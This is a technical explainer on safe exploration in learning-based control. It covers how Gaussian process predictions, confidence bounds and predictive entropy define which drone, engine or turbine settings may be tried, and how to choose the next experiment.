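# How Predictive Entropy Guides Safe Exploration in Learning-Based Control

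## The problem of learning to control a system without damaging it

Learning-based control is the use of data to design controllers for machines such as drones, cars and turbines. The designer only partly understands how the machine behaves, and learns the rest by measuring what it does as it runs. Safe exploration is the study of how to collect those measurements without damaging the machine or hurting anyone near it.

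Suppose an engineer is tuning the controller of a small four-rotor drone by trial. The controller's gain sets how hard the motors respond when the drone drifts out of position. At gains of 1.0 and 1.2, the drone held its position but responded a little sluggishly. A flight at 1.3 will almost certainly go well, but the engineer will learn almost nothing from it. At 3.0, the drone might respond much more crisply, or it might start to oscillate and hit the wall. Because nobody can predict the result, the flight at 3.0 is both more dangerous and more informative than the one at 1.3. A method for safe exploration therefore has to treat uncertainty both as a reason to forbid an action and as a reason to try it.

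People learn to control a system without damaging it by gradually extending what they can already do. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice pilot of a model helicopter who spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, then puts it straight back down. The pilot repeats this a little higher each time, but always low enough to land safely if the power were cut. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) proposes the same approach for an autonomous flying vehicle, which should hover at first, then fly slowly enough to stop whenever it detects an obstacle, and fly fast only once it has learned about its surroundings.

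Most learning algorithms explore with little care for safety. Epsilon-greedy exploration picks a random action some fraction of the time, and R-max treats actions it has not tried enough as if they gave the highest possible reward. Neither tries to avoid danger, as Dario Amodei and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The theory behind such algorithms usually assumes ergodicity, which means the system can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is eventually reversible. A helicopter violates this assumption because it cannot recover from a crash on its own. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place.

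### Dynamics, policies and the safe seed

At each moment the machine is in some state x (for the flying vehicle, its position, velocity and tilt), and the controller applies an action u (the power to each motor). The dynamics, x' = f(x, u, w), determine the next state x' from the current state, the action and random disturbances w, such as gusts. In learning-based control the dynamics are at least partly unknown. The policy, u = π(x), is the rule the controller uses to choose an action in each state. A constraint is a limit on states or actions, such as a minimum distance between the flying vehicle and the walls. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues write constraints in the general form g(x, u) ≤ 0 in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026).

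A system that satisfies a constraint now may still violate it a second later. A vehicle half a metre from a wall and moving towards it at five metres per second has not hit the wall yet, but it cannot brake in time. For this reason, safety in control theory usually rests on invariance. The designer looks for a set of states, all of which satisfy the constraint, that the system need never leave.

The learner also needs a safe starting point, because if it knew nothing about which actions were safe, its first action could cause damage. The methods therefore assume a safe seed, an input or policy that the designer knows to be safe before learning starts. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) assumes a backup controller and a region that the system never leaves while that controller is in charge. For a car on a highway, the seed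 could be a simple controller that keeps the car near the centre of its lane at low speed. The learner collects its first data inside the region and leaves it only when it can show that some sequence of actions leads back. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the seed is a set of points known to be safe, from which a rover explores unmapped terrain.

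A safe seed is a substantial assumption, and Koller and colleagues concede that such a region and controller are hard to find for general systems. But it is a weaker assumption than having a full model, and many machines already have a cautious controller that works.

### Three kinds of safety constraint

Papers on safe learning define "safe" differently. The strictest definition requires that, at every time t, the state stay in the permitted set X and the action in the permitted set U. Koller and colleagues start from this requirement but then drop it. Because unknown dynamics can't be predicted with certainty, no controller can in general meet it without further assumptions, except the backup controller, which keeps the system in a region already known to be safe.

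What they adopt instead is a bound on the probability of violation:

Pr[ for all t: xₜ ∈ X and uₜ ∈ U ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small number such as 0.05. The position of "for all t" matters. Here it stands inside the probability, so δ covers the entire operation of the system. A bound on each step separately is far weaker: if every step carries an independent 1% chance of violation, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. Readers should also check what δ means in a given paper. For Moldovan and Abbeel it is the probability that the system can get home again, so a cautious user sets it near one, whereas for Koller and colleagues a cautious user sets it near zero.

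The third kind limits an average. The designer assigns a cost c to unsafe states and actions and requires that the expected total stay within a budget d:

E[ Σ c(xₖ, uₖ) ] ≤ d.

Schoellig and colleagues note that this form is particularly common in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards by trial and error, and that it replaces strict guarantees with guarantees about long-run or average behaviour. Berkenkamp warns that a system can satisfy a constraint in expectation and still violate the underlying limit frequently. For example, if the limit is an average of one scrape against the wall per flight, ninety clean flights and ten flights with ten scrapes each meet it exactly. An average may be acceptable for a constraint on gearbox wear, where damage adds up slowly, but it is close to meaningless for a crash that destroys the vehicle.

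All three kinds depend on someone having written down the right limit. Berkenkamp distinguishes the danger of not knowing the environment from the danger of a badly specified objective, which would remain even with a perfect model. Safe exploration deals with the first danger.

### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

To trade danger against learning, a controller needs a number for how unsure its model is. Entropy is one such number. For a quantity y with probability density p(y), the (differential) entropy is

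H = −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy,

the average of −ln p(y), which is large for outcomes the model thought unlikely. A distribution concentrated on a narrow range has low entropy and a spread-out one has high entropy. Predictive entropy is the entropy of a model's distribution over the outcome it is asked to predict, for instance where the vehicle will be one second from now.

For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ² the integral has a simple answer. Taking the logarithm of the Gaussian density gives −ln p(y) = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The average of (y − μ)² is σ² by definition, so the second term averages to ½, and

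H = ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½ = ½ ln(2πeσ²).

The entropy of a Gaussian does not depend on its mean and rises with its variance. With σ = 1 it is about 1.42 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and doubling σ always adds ln 2, or about 0.69. Differential entropy is negative when σ is below about 0.24, and it changes with the units of measurement. A single value is therefore less useful than a comparison between candidate actions.

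Many methods with formal guarantees make predictions with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. If the measurement noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, the action with the highest predictive entropy is also the one with the highest variance. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) uses this to formulate safe data collection as choosing the point x that maximises the predictive standard deviation σ(x), subject to a limit on the probability that the point is unsafe, P_unsafe(x) ≤ α. The model's uncertainty affects both the objective and the constraint, so a more uncertain point scores higher on the objective but is usually harder to approve as safe.

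### Noise and ignorance

High predictive entropy can have two causes. One is randomness in the system, called aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot remove. Even someone who knew the system's dynamics perfectly could not predict exactly what it would do next. The other cause is a lack of relevant training data, which can leave the model uncertain even when the dynamics are fairly regular. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it.

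Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, separate the two by asking how much entropy would remain if the model were known. Let M stand for the unknown true model (in their case, the weights of a neural network), over which the learner holds a probability distribution. Then, for a given state and action,

H(y) = E_M[ H(y | M) ] + I(y; M).

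The left side is the total predictive entropy. The first term on the right is the entropy of the prediction if a given candidate model is true, averaged over all candidates. Any uncertainty that remains once the model is fixed must come from noise, so this term is the aleatoric part. The remaining term, I(y; M), is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is the epistemic part.

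The formula is useful for exploration because mutual information is symmetric. I(y; M) also equals the expected drop in the entropy of M from observing y, which is how much the learner should expect to learn about the dynamics from the experiment. Computing that drop directly would require refitting the model to every result the experiment might produce, but the decomposition gives the same number from predictions the model can already make.

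Two predictions can have the same total uncertainty for different reasons. Suppose the flying vehicle can visit one of two places, and the model predicts its sideways drift there, in decimetres, over the next second. One place is above a fan whose turbulence the vehicle has met hundreds of times. The other is a corner it has never entered, where a steady draught of unknown strength may blow. In both places the prediction is a Gaussian with mean zero and total variance 1.

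| | Above the fan | In the unvisited corner |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to noise | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Variance due to ignorance | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Total predictive entropy (nats) | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Aleatoric part | 1.41 | −0.88 |
| Epistemic part (mutual information) | 0.005 | 2.30 |
| Predictive standard deviation after one visit | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Ranking places by total entropy does not distinguish the corner from the fan, even though one visit to the corner removes nearly all the uncertainty there and a visit to the fan removes none.

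The total uncertainty is, however, the right quantity for deciding whether to permit a single visit. If a wall stands two decimetres away on one side, the chance of hitting it is about 2.3% in either place, and a collision would do the same damage in both. The two places differ over repeated visits. Above the fan, the disturbance is independent on each visit, so the chance of at least one collision in ten visits rises to about 20%. In the corner, the draught is the same each time, so a vehicle that survives the first visit will probably survive the rest, and the chance of a collision over ten visits is only about 3%.

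Treating ignorance about a system as randomness in it can make an unsafe plan look safe. For example, the door on a learner's only way home may be either always open or always locked, with equal probability. Averaging the two possibilities gives a model in which the door opens half the time, and under that model enough attempts are certain to succeed. In fact, there is a 50% chance that the learner never gets home. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar counterexample, with two equally probable models, to show that a policy can be safe under the average model but unsafe under the learner's actual beliefs.

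Depeweg and colleagues tested the decomposition on toy problems. In one, the learner had to fit a curve with noise that varied along its length, y = 7 sin(x) + 3|cos(x/2)|ε, from 750 points clustered in three places. The estimated epistemic part was high in the gaps between the clusters, where new data would help most. A companion paper, *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), reports that total entropy failed to pick out those gaps. It then compares choosing new data by the epistemic part with choosing it by total entropy over 150 rounds, scoring each by the log-likelihood the resulting model gives to fresh test data (higher is better). On the varying-noise curve, the epistemic criterion scored −1.79 against −1.92 for total entropy. On a simulated control problem with abrupt, lopsided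 randomness, it scored 1.18 against 0.57. On a third problem, where total entropy rose and fell much as its epistemic part did, the scores were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06.

The experiments used small problems, with five repetitions each, and the accuracy of the split depends on the approximation used to compute it. One setting of the approximate inference method agreed well with a slower reference method, but other settings did not. The paper also acknowledges that entropy is difficult to estimate when the outcome has many dimensions. Still, the results show that the distinction can matter in practice, and that it matters most where noise is uneven.

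Even if a learner can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty perfectly, its designer must still decide how to treat the epistemic part. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica and colleagues, 2023) gives the planner a bonus for epistemic uncertainty and a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty. It illustrates the reasoning with a maze in which three bridges cross a pool of lava. The longest has walls. A shorter one has none, so it is dangerous until the agent learns to cross it. Random gusts sweep the shortest, and the agent cannot learn to predict them. Depeweg and colleagues instead penalise epistemic uncertainty in their work on control. This suits the machines they consider, such as turbines, where the learner receives a fixed batch of past data and cannot reduce its uncertainty by experimenting. A bonus makes more sense where the learner may gather more data. Vlastelica and colleagues keep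 their safety check separate from the bonus, and the check counts a predicted violation against a plan whatever the source of the uncertainty.

### Two other entropies

Reinforcement learning uses the word entropy for two further quantities, and neither measures what a model knows about the system.

Policy entropy is the randomness of the controller's choices. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a reward for it so that the policy keeps varying its actions instead of settling on one too early. A vehicle that picks its motor power at random has high policy entropy even if its model predicts the effect of every setting exactly. A vehicle whose policy has no randomness can still fly into the unvisited corner, where predictive entropy is high.

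State-visitation entropy measures how evenly a controller spreads its time over the possible states. Berkenkamp defines the state-visitation probability by summing the probability of being in each state over the steps of a run. Its entropy is high for a vehicle that patrols every part of a room equally, even if it has already mapped the room and has nothing left to learn about it. Maximising this entropy tends to produce varied data, so it can be used for exploration. But a controller can compute it without a model of the consequences of its actions, so the entropy alone cannot be used to determine which actions to avoid.

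### Where the problem comes from

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the problem of "dual control" in a series of papers at the start of the 1960s. A controller must use the same inputs to steer a partly unknown system and to learn about it, and the best input for one purpose is seldom the best for the other. Feldbaum weighed the two by their expected loss, but the exact calculation is intractable for all but very small problems.

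In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel added a hard safety requirement to exploration in Markov decision processes, the standard model of a system whose next state depends, with some probability, only on the present state and action. They called a policy safe if the system, when recalled at a random time, can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. A single return plan must achieve this across the possible models, because the true model is unknown. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely. Their algorithm therefore plans with the average model but subtracts a correction wherever the transitions are uncertain. This gives a lower bound on the true probability of return, so the policies it accepts are safe, though it may also reject some safe ones. The algorithm handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells and a simulated exploration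 of Martian terrain.

Two 2015 papers approached the problem with Gaussian processes. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) considered systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines, for which engineers want an accurate model from few measurements but some operating points would cause damage. Their method separates safe regions from unsafe ones and uses an entropy criterion to choose where to measure next, and a theorem bounds the probability of failure. They tested it on balancing an inverted pendulum. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) were more interested in finding the best setting than in learning a complete model. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, provably converges to the best result it can reach without violating the safety constraint. They applied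 it to problems including therapeutic spinal cord stimulation, where an unsafe setting could harm the patient.

A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration among five practical research problems in AI safety and called it arguably the most studied of them. The paper acknowledges that hard-coded rules are often enough, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but an agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways to list. Amodei and colleagues also suspect that cleverer exploration could be more harmful than random exploration, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random.

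They noted that nobody had yet tested the existing risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks. Researchers have since done much of that work, but ten years later Schoellig and colleagues still describe getting reliable uncertainty estimates from neural networks as a non-trivial problem. They point to probabilistic models such as Gaussian processes as the more systematic way to track what a controller does not know.

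## How a prediction and its uncertainty define what may be tried

A controller can treat uncertainty as a reason to forbid an action only if its model puts a number on that uncertainty at inputs nobody has tried. Gaussian process regression supplies such a number. It needs a quantity to predict, so the designer first expresses safety as a function f(x) that is positive when input x is safe and negative when it is not. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2018), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, do this for a fuel injection system with a maximum pressure ψ_max. From each measured pressure ψ they compute

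z = 1 − exp((ψ − ψ_max)/c),

where the constant c sets how steeply z falls near the limit. The value is close to 1 at low pressure, zero at the limit and negative above it. Nobody knows in advance which engine settings lead to which z, but every run of the engine yields some noisy measurements of it.

### From the kernel to a prediction

The designer starts by choosing a kernel, a function k(x, x') that states how strongly the values of f at two inputs should be related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

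k(x, x') = s² exp(−(x − x')² / 2ℓ²).

The prior variance s² determines how far f typically strays from its average. The length scale ℓ determines how far apart two inputs must be before the values of f there are only weakly correlated. With s = ℓ = 1, the correlation between f(x) and f(x') is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 2.

A GP treats the values of f at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by the kernel. If the measurements carry independent Gaussian noise of variance λ, they belong to the same joint distribution, and the standard rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian on another gives the prediction at a new input x. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction (called the posterior) is Gaussian with mean and variance

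μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here y lists the measured values, K is the table of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured input, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance minus the part the measurements explain.

The second formula does not contain the measured values y, so before running an experiment, a learner can calculate how uncertain it will be afterwards, as long as the kernel stays fixed. In practice, designers often fit s, ℓ and λ to data by maximising the likelihood of the measurements. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, warn that this optimisation has local minima and can return unreliable values, and any error in them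 carries over to σ.

### The safe set after one measurement

A confidence bound is the mean plus or minus β standard deviations. The safe set contains every input whose lower bound clears the safety threshold, which is zero here, together with the safe seed x₀:

S = { x : μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0 } ∪ { x₀ }.

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, use exactly this definition.

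Take the drone from the introduction, and let x be the distance of its gain from a setting it has already flown, in units of the length scale. Let f(x) be its margin of safety. The kernel is squared-exponential with prior variance 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the only measurement so far is a margin of 1.5 at x = 0. With one measurement the formulas shrink to

μ(x) = 1.5 k(x, 0) / 1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)² / 1.01.

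| x | μ | σ | Entropy of f(x) (nats) | μ − 2σ | μ − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.10 | −0.89 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.86 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.42 | −1.98 | −2.98 |

The engineer may fly at x = 0.5 with β = 2 but not with β = 3, although the data and the prediction are the same. At x = 0.75, the lower bound is negative even with β = 2, so that flight is forbidden, although the best guess of the margin is a comfortable 1.12. A measurement there would also be more informative, reducing the model's entropy by 1.90 nats, compared with 1.59 at x = 0.5. Among the inputs with μ above the threshold, raising β excludes the most informative ones first.

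The refusal can be temporary. Suppose the engineer flies at a gain of 0.5 and measures a margin of 1.3. The standard deviation at 0.75 then falls from 0.66 to 0.19, and the lower bound for β = 2 rises from −0.20 to 0.74, so the engineer may now try a gain of 0.75.

The last row of the table shows how the prior affects safety. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean of zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the rule certifies nothing there. If the designer had chosen a prior mean of 3, the rule with β = 2 would have certified every input before the first flight.

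### Reading the rule as a risk at each point

In the research on safe active learning that followed Schreiter and colleagues, β comes from a tolerated probability. Under the GP's own distribution, the probability that x is unsafe is

P_unsafe(x) = Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Requiring this to be at most α is the same as requiring μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0 with β = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). So β = 2 corresponds to a 2.3% risk at each point and β = 3 to about 0.13%. In the drone example, the flight at 0.5 has a 0.3% risk and the flight at 0.75 a 4.5% risk. An engineer who tolerated 5% per flight would allow both.

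Because the constraint limits the risk of each experiment separately, the total risk accumulates over many experiments. It grows nearly as fast as the constraint permits, because the most uncertain input the learner may try tends to lie at the edge of the safe set, where the risk is close to α. Zimmer and colleagues prove that if the designer sets α = δ/N, the probability of a violation in the next N experiments is at most δ. For 100 experiments and a total risk of 5%, α is 0.05% and β is about 3.3.

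Their theorem assumes that the GP is calibrated, meaning that the true value falls within any given number of standard deviations exactly as often as a Gaussian predicts. The resulting risk is a Bayesian probability. It is the fraction of functions compatible with the data that would be unsafe at x, treating f as a random draw from the GP. But a real drone has one fixed f, and if that function is unusual under the chosen kernel, a stated risk of 0.05% is a poor guide to the actual danger.

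### A bound for all inputs and all times

Algorithms with formal guarantees, such as SafeOpt, ask for more. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for every input x and every time t.

If f lies inside all the intervals at once, every input that is ever certified is safe, however the learner chooses among them. The learner can also keep the highest lower bound found so far at each input, so a certified input stays certified even if β later grows.

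The cost of "every" is easiest to see with a finite list of inputs. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, consider a function drawn from a known GP over a set D of candidates. At one input and one time, a Gaussian lies more than b standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−b²/2). Adding this up over all |D| inputs gives at most |D| exp(−b²/2). To cover every round as well, they allow round t a share 6δ/(π²t²) of the total risk, and these shares sum to δ over all t. Solving for b gives

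b = √( 2 ln( |D| t² π² / 6δ ) ).

With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 4.6 in the first round and 6.3 in the hundredth. For a single two-sided prediction at the same 5% risk, it is 1.96.

This counting argument fails when x can vary continuously, because |D| is then infinite. It is also wasteful, since neighbouring inputs have nearly the same value and tend to violate their bounds together. And it still assumes that f was drawn from the GP. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, avoid all three problems. They treat f as fixed but unknown, let the probability refer only to the measurement noise, and prove that the bound holds for all inputs and times with

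β = ‖f‖ + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

Here δ is the tolerated probability that the bound ever fails. R is the size of the noise, whose extreme values must be no more likely than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. The maximum information gain γ measures the most the learner could have learned about f from the number of measurements made so far. ‖f‖ is the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions for which this norm is finite. Since f is unknown, the designer must replace ‖f‖ with an upper limit B.

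The two parts of β account for two sources of error. Even with perfect measurements, the GP mean would smooth over some of the detail in f, and that error is at most ‖f‖σ(x). Noise also pulls the mean away from f, and the square-root term accounts for this. The hard part of the proof is bounding the accumulated noise at all times simultaneously, even though each input the learner picks depends on earlier noise.

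### What the RKHS norm measures

The RKHS norm is a measure of how complex a function is relative to the kernel. It is large for functions that take large values or that change sharply over distances shorter than the length scale. A function built from kernel-shaped bumps, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), has the squared norm

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

In the drone example, a single bump of height 1.5 centred on x = 0 has norm 1.5, the smallest possible for any function that reaches 1.5. A function that equals 1.5 at x = 0 and drops to zero by x = 0.75 has a norm of at least 2.3. This minimum rises to 3.2 if the function reaches zero by x = 0.5, and to 7.6 if it does so by x = 0.2. By stating a limit B on the norm, the designer therefore promises that the safety margin never falls more steeply than a certain amount.

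The assumed limit on the function's norm is hard to check because the norm depends on the kernel. The same function can have a modest norm at one length scale and an infinite one at another. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) identify this limit as the most delicate assumption behind SafeOpt, because engineers can rarely derive it from what they know about a machine.

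The uniform bound's assumption of a finite RKHS norm also conflicts with the Bayesian reading. Scampicchio and colleagues note that the posterior mean of a GP belongs to the RKHS of its kernel, but a function drawn at random from the same GP lies outside it with probability one. Such a function has infinite norm and is too rough for the bound to cover. The chance constraint and the uniform bound use the same μ and σ but make different assumptions about the function being measured. Chowdhury and Gopalan accordingly call the GP only an aid to designing the algorithm.

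### Information gain inside the safety margin

The remaining symbol, γ, links the width of the safety margin to entropy. For a set A of measured inputs, the information gain is the mutual information I(y; M) from the introduction, with f in place of M. A Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ has entropy ½ ln det(2πeΣ). The measurements have covariance K + λI, which falls to λI once f is known, so the gain is

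I(y_A; f) = ½ ln det( I + K/λ ).

The maximum information gain γₜ is the largest value this can take for any t inputs.

γ behaves like a count of the separate things to learn. In the drone example, the first measurement yields ½ ln 101, or 2.31 nats, of information. A second measurement at the same gain adds only 0.34, while one at a distant gain adds nearly another 2.31. *Efficient kernelized bandit algorithms via exploration distributions* (2025) describes γ as the effective dimension of the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1), so β rises slowly. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the known bounds on γ grow as a power of t.

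Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem is hard to apply in practice because it sets λ slightly above 1, which rules out the drone's noise variance of 0.01, and because γ, a maximum over all possible sets of inputs, is hard to compute exactly. In their test on temperature sensors, they set γ to 1 after cross-validation.

Fiedler and colleagues recommend a version that uses only the inputs actually measured. For λ up to 1 it reads

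β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The log-determinant is twice the information gain from the data actually collected, so the formula uses that gain in place of the maximum possible gain. Fiedler and colleagues trace the result to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis and note that machine learning researchers seldom used it and later rediscovered it.

Suppose the drone's engineer assumes that ‖f‖ is at most 2 and sets R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. After one measurement, ln det(I + K/λ) = ln 101 = 4.62 and 2 ln(1/δ) = 5.99, so β = 2 + √10.61 = 5.26. The table shows how far from x = 0 the engineer may go under each rule.

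| Rule | β | Certified out to x = |
|---|---|---|
| 5% risk at each point | 1.64 | 0.77 |
| β = 2 | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| β = 3 | 3.00 | 0.46 |
| 5% risk over 100 experiments | 3.29 | 0.42 |
| All inputs and times, ‖f‖ ≤ 2, δ = 5% | 5.26 | 0.26 |

The last rule allows about a third of the range that a 5% risk per flight would allow. Older formulas were far more restrictive. Srinivas and colleagues derived one for functions of bounded norm, √(2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)), which gives a β of about 186 for the second flight, so only the seed would qualify.

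Some of the newer bound's caution comes from the mathematics rather than real danger. If the measurement of 1.5 were exact, no function with a norm of at most 2 could reach zero before x = 0.91. The general formula stops at 0.26 because its single multiplier has to cover noise, every input and every later round. This helps explain why practitioners often choose β by hand. The SafeOpt software package, for example, sets it to 2 by default, which loses the guarantee and can lead to safety violations.

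### Certifying neighbours from a limit on slope

A designer who knows how fast the safety margin can change has another way to certify inputs. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L |x − x'|

for all pairs of inputs. If the lower bound at a certified input x is 1, then f is still non-negative at every x' within a distance 1/L of it. The original version of SafeOpt, by Sui and colleagues, expands its safe set this way. It takes the lower confidence bound at each input already certified, subtracts L times the distance to a neighbour, and certifies the neighbour if the result stays above the threshold.

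With β = 3, the drone's lower bound at x = 0 is 1.19. If L = 1, this one measurement certifies every gain out to 1.19, including the flight at 0.75 that the confidence bound had excluded. If L = 4, it certifies gains only out to 0.30, less than the 0.46 that the GP certifies on its own. L = 1 would be a bold assumption here, because the slope of a function drawn from this GP exceeds 1 in magnitude at any given point about a third of the time.

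A limit on a function's norm implies a limit on its slope. For the squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1, any function with norm at most B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. In the drone example, this gives L = 2. The guaranteed lower bound at x = 0 is 1.49 − 5.26 × 0.10 = 0.96, so the engineer may go out to 0.48 instead of 0.26 without new assumptions or data.

Researchers disagree about whether to use a separate Lipschitz constant. Bottero and colleagues leave it out because they consider it another critical parameter that is hard to set in practice. Fiedler and colleagues prefer it to the norm because it has a plain physical meaning, the fastest rate at which the measured quantity can change. But they warn against estimating it from data during safe learning, because the experiments needed for the estimate would also have to be safe.

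### The risk along a whole trajectory

Many machines cannot jump from one setting to another. An engine that moves to a new speed and fuel pressure passes through the settings in between, any of which may violate the limit. If the bound holds for all inputs at once, a path whose points all lie in the safe set is safe with the same probability 1 − δ. Under the pointwise reading, the designer also has to calculate the probability that f drops below zero anywhere along the path.

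The probability that a path is unsafe at one or more points is at least the largest risk at any single point and at most the sum of the risks. For 50 points with a 0.3% risk each, the range is 0.3% to 15%. Where the probability falls in that range depends on how strongly neighbouring points are correlated, which the GP's covariance describes. The probability has no closed formula, so Zimmer and colleagues approximate it numerically. The usual method is to simulate many possible functions from the GP along the path and count how many dip below zero.

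The learner must simulate many functions when the permitted risk α is small, because it is counting rare events. For a path whose risk is close to α, the relative error after M simulations is about 1/√(Mα). With α = 0.001, reducing this error to 10% takes about 100,000 simulations for each candidate path.

*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* replaces most of the counting with a result from probability theory, the Borell–TIS inequality. The inequality concerns a GP with mean zero, so the first step is to rescale the prediction. If Z(t) is the predicted safety value at point t of the path and μ(t) > 0 is its mean, define

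X(t) = (μ(t) − Z(t)) / μ(t).

X has mean zero, and it reaches 1 exactly where Z reaches the safety threshold. Let m be the median, over simulated functions, of the highest value X takes along the path. Then, as long as m is at most 1,

P(violation anywhere on the path) ≤ 1 − Φ( (1 − m)/v ),

where v is the largest value of σ(t)/μ(t) along the path.

The bound is closely related to the pointwise rule. 1/v is the smallest distance, in standard deviations, between the prediction and the threshold along the path. The formula multiplies this distance by 1 − m to account for the risk of crossing the threshold at other points. If the prediction at the worst point is 4 standard deviations clear of the threshold and m is 0.2, the path gets the same bound as a single point 3.2 standard deviations clear. That bound is 0.07%, compared with 0.003% for the worst point alone.

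Estimating a median takes far fewer simulations than estimating the probability of a rare event, since half of all simulated functions fall on each side of the median. The method also stops simulating as soon as a confidence interval shows which side of α the bound lies on. Because the inequality gives only an upper limit, that limit can exceed α even for an acceptable path. The preferred version therefore uses the inequality only to approve paths, and rejects a path only when direct counting shows too many violations.

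On a one-dimensional example with 50 points, the median-based bound came very close to the result of a million simulations. In a two-dimensional test with equal computing time for each method, methods using the bound completed up to 6.5 times as many rounds of exploration as ordinary simulation. They also learned more accurate models of a fuel injection system when α was 0.001. The bound makes each decision somewhat more cautious than necessary, but it saves time for more measurements, which more than made up for the added caution in these tests. The calculation checks the path only at a finite number of points, and any errors in the GP's mean and variance carry over into the result.

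## How entropy picks the next experiment

A safe set usually contains far more experiments than it is practical to run, so the learner also needs a rule for choosing among them. With β = 2, the drone's engineer may fly any gain out to x = 0.66. The best choice depends on whether the engineer wants an accurate model of the drone, the single best gain or a map of the safe gains. Each goal requires different measurements, and researchers have developed a selection rule for each.

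### Measuring where the model is least certain

Safe active learning aims for an accurate model, so Schreiter and colleagues measure at the safe point with the highest entropy. When the noise is the same everywhere, this is the safe point with the largest σ(x).

Zimmer and colleagues adapt this rule to machines that have to pass through intermediate settings. Their learner plans one ramp at a time, a straight path from the current setting to a new end point η, with m measurements along the way. The GP predicts those m outputs jointly, with a covariance matrix Σ(η), and the ramp with the highest entropy is the one for which the determinant of Σ(η) is largest. After some initial ramps in a region known to be safe, each round has four steps:

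1. The learner updates two GPs, one for the output it wants to model and one for the safety value.
2. It searches for the end point η that maximises det Σ(η), considering only ramps on which all m safety values are positive with probability above 1 − α.
3. It drives the machine along the chosen ramp and records the output and the safety value at each point.
4. It adds the results to the data and plans the next ramp from where the machine now stands.

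Choosing the ramp with the larger determinant helps avoid redundant measurements. If a ramp has two points that each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, measuring one almost reveals the other, and the determinant is only 0.02. A ramp with two uncorrelated points of variance 0.5 has half the total variance but a determinant of 0.25, so the learner chooses it.

Zimmer and colleagues tested the method on a physical fuel injection system with a pressure limit of 18 MPa. They wanted to predict the pressure in the fuel rail from seven inputs, which were current and recent values of the engine speed and control signal. The learner started with 25 trajectories around a safe point chosen by an expert, then planned 250 ramps of five points each. Over five repetitions, its model improved faster than one trained on randomly chosen ramps that had passed the same safety check, and mapped the safe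 region sooner.

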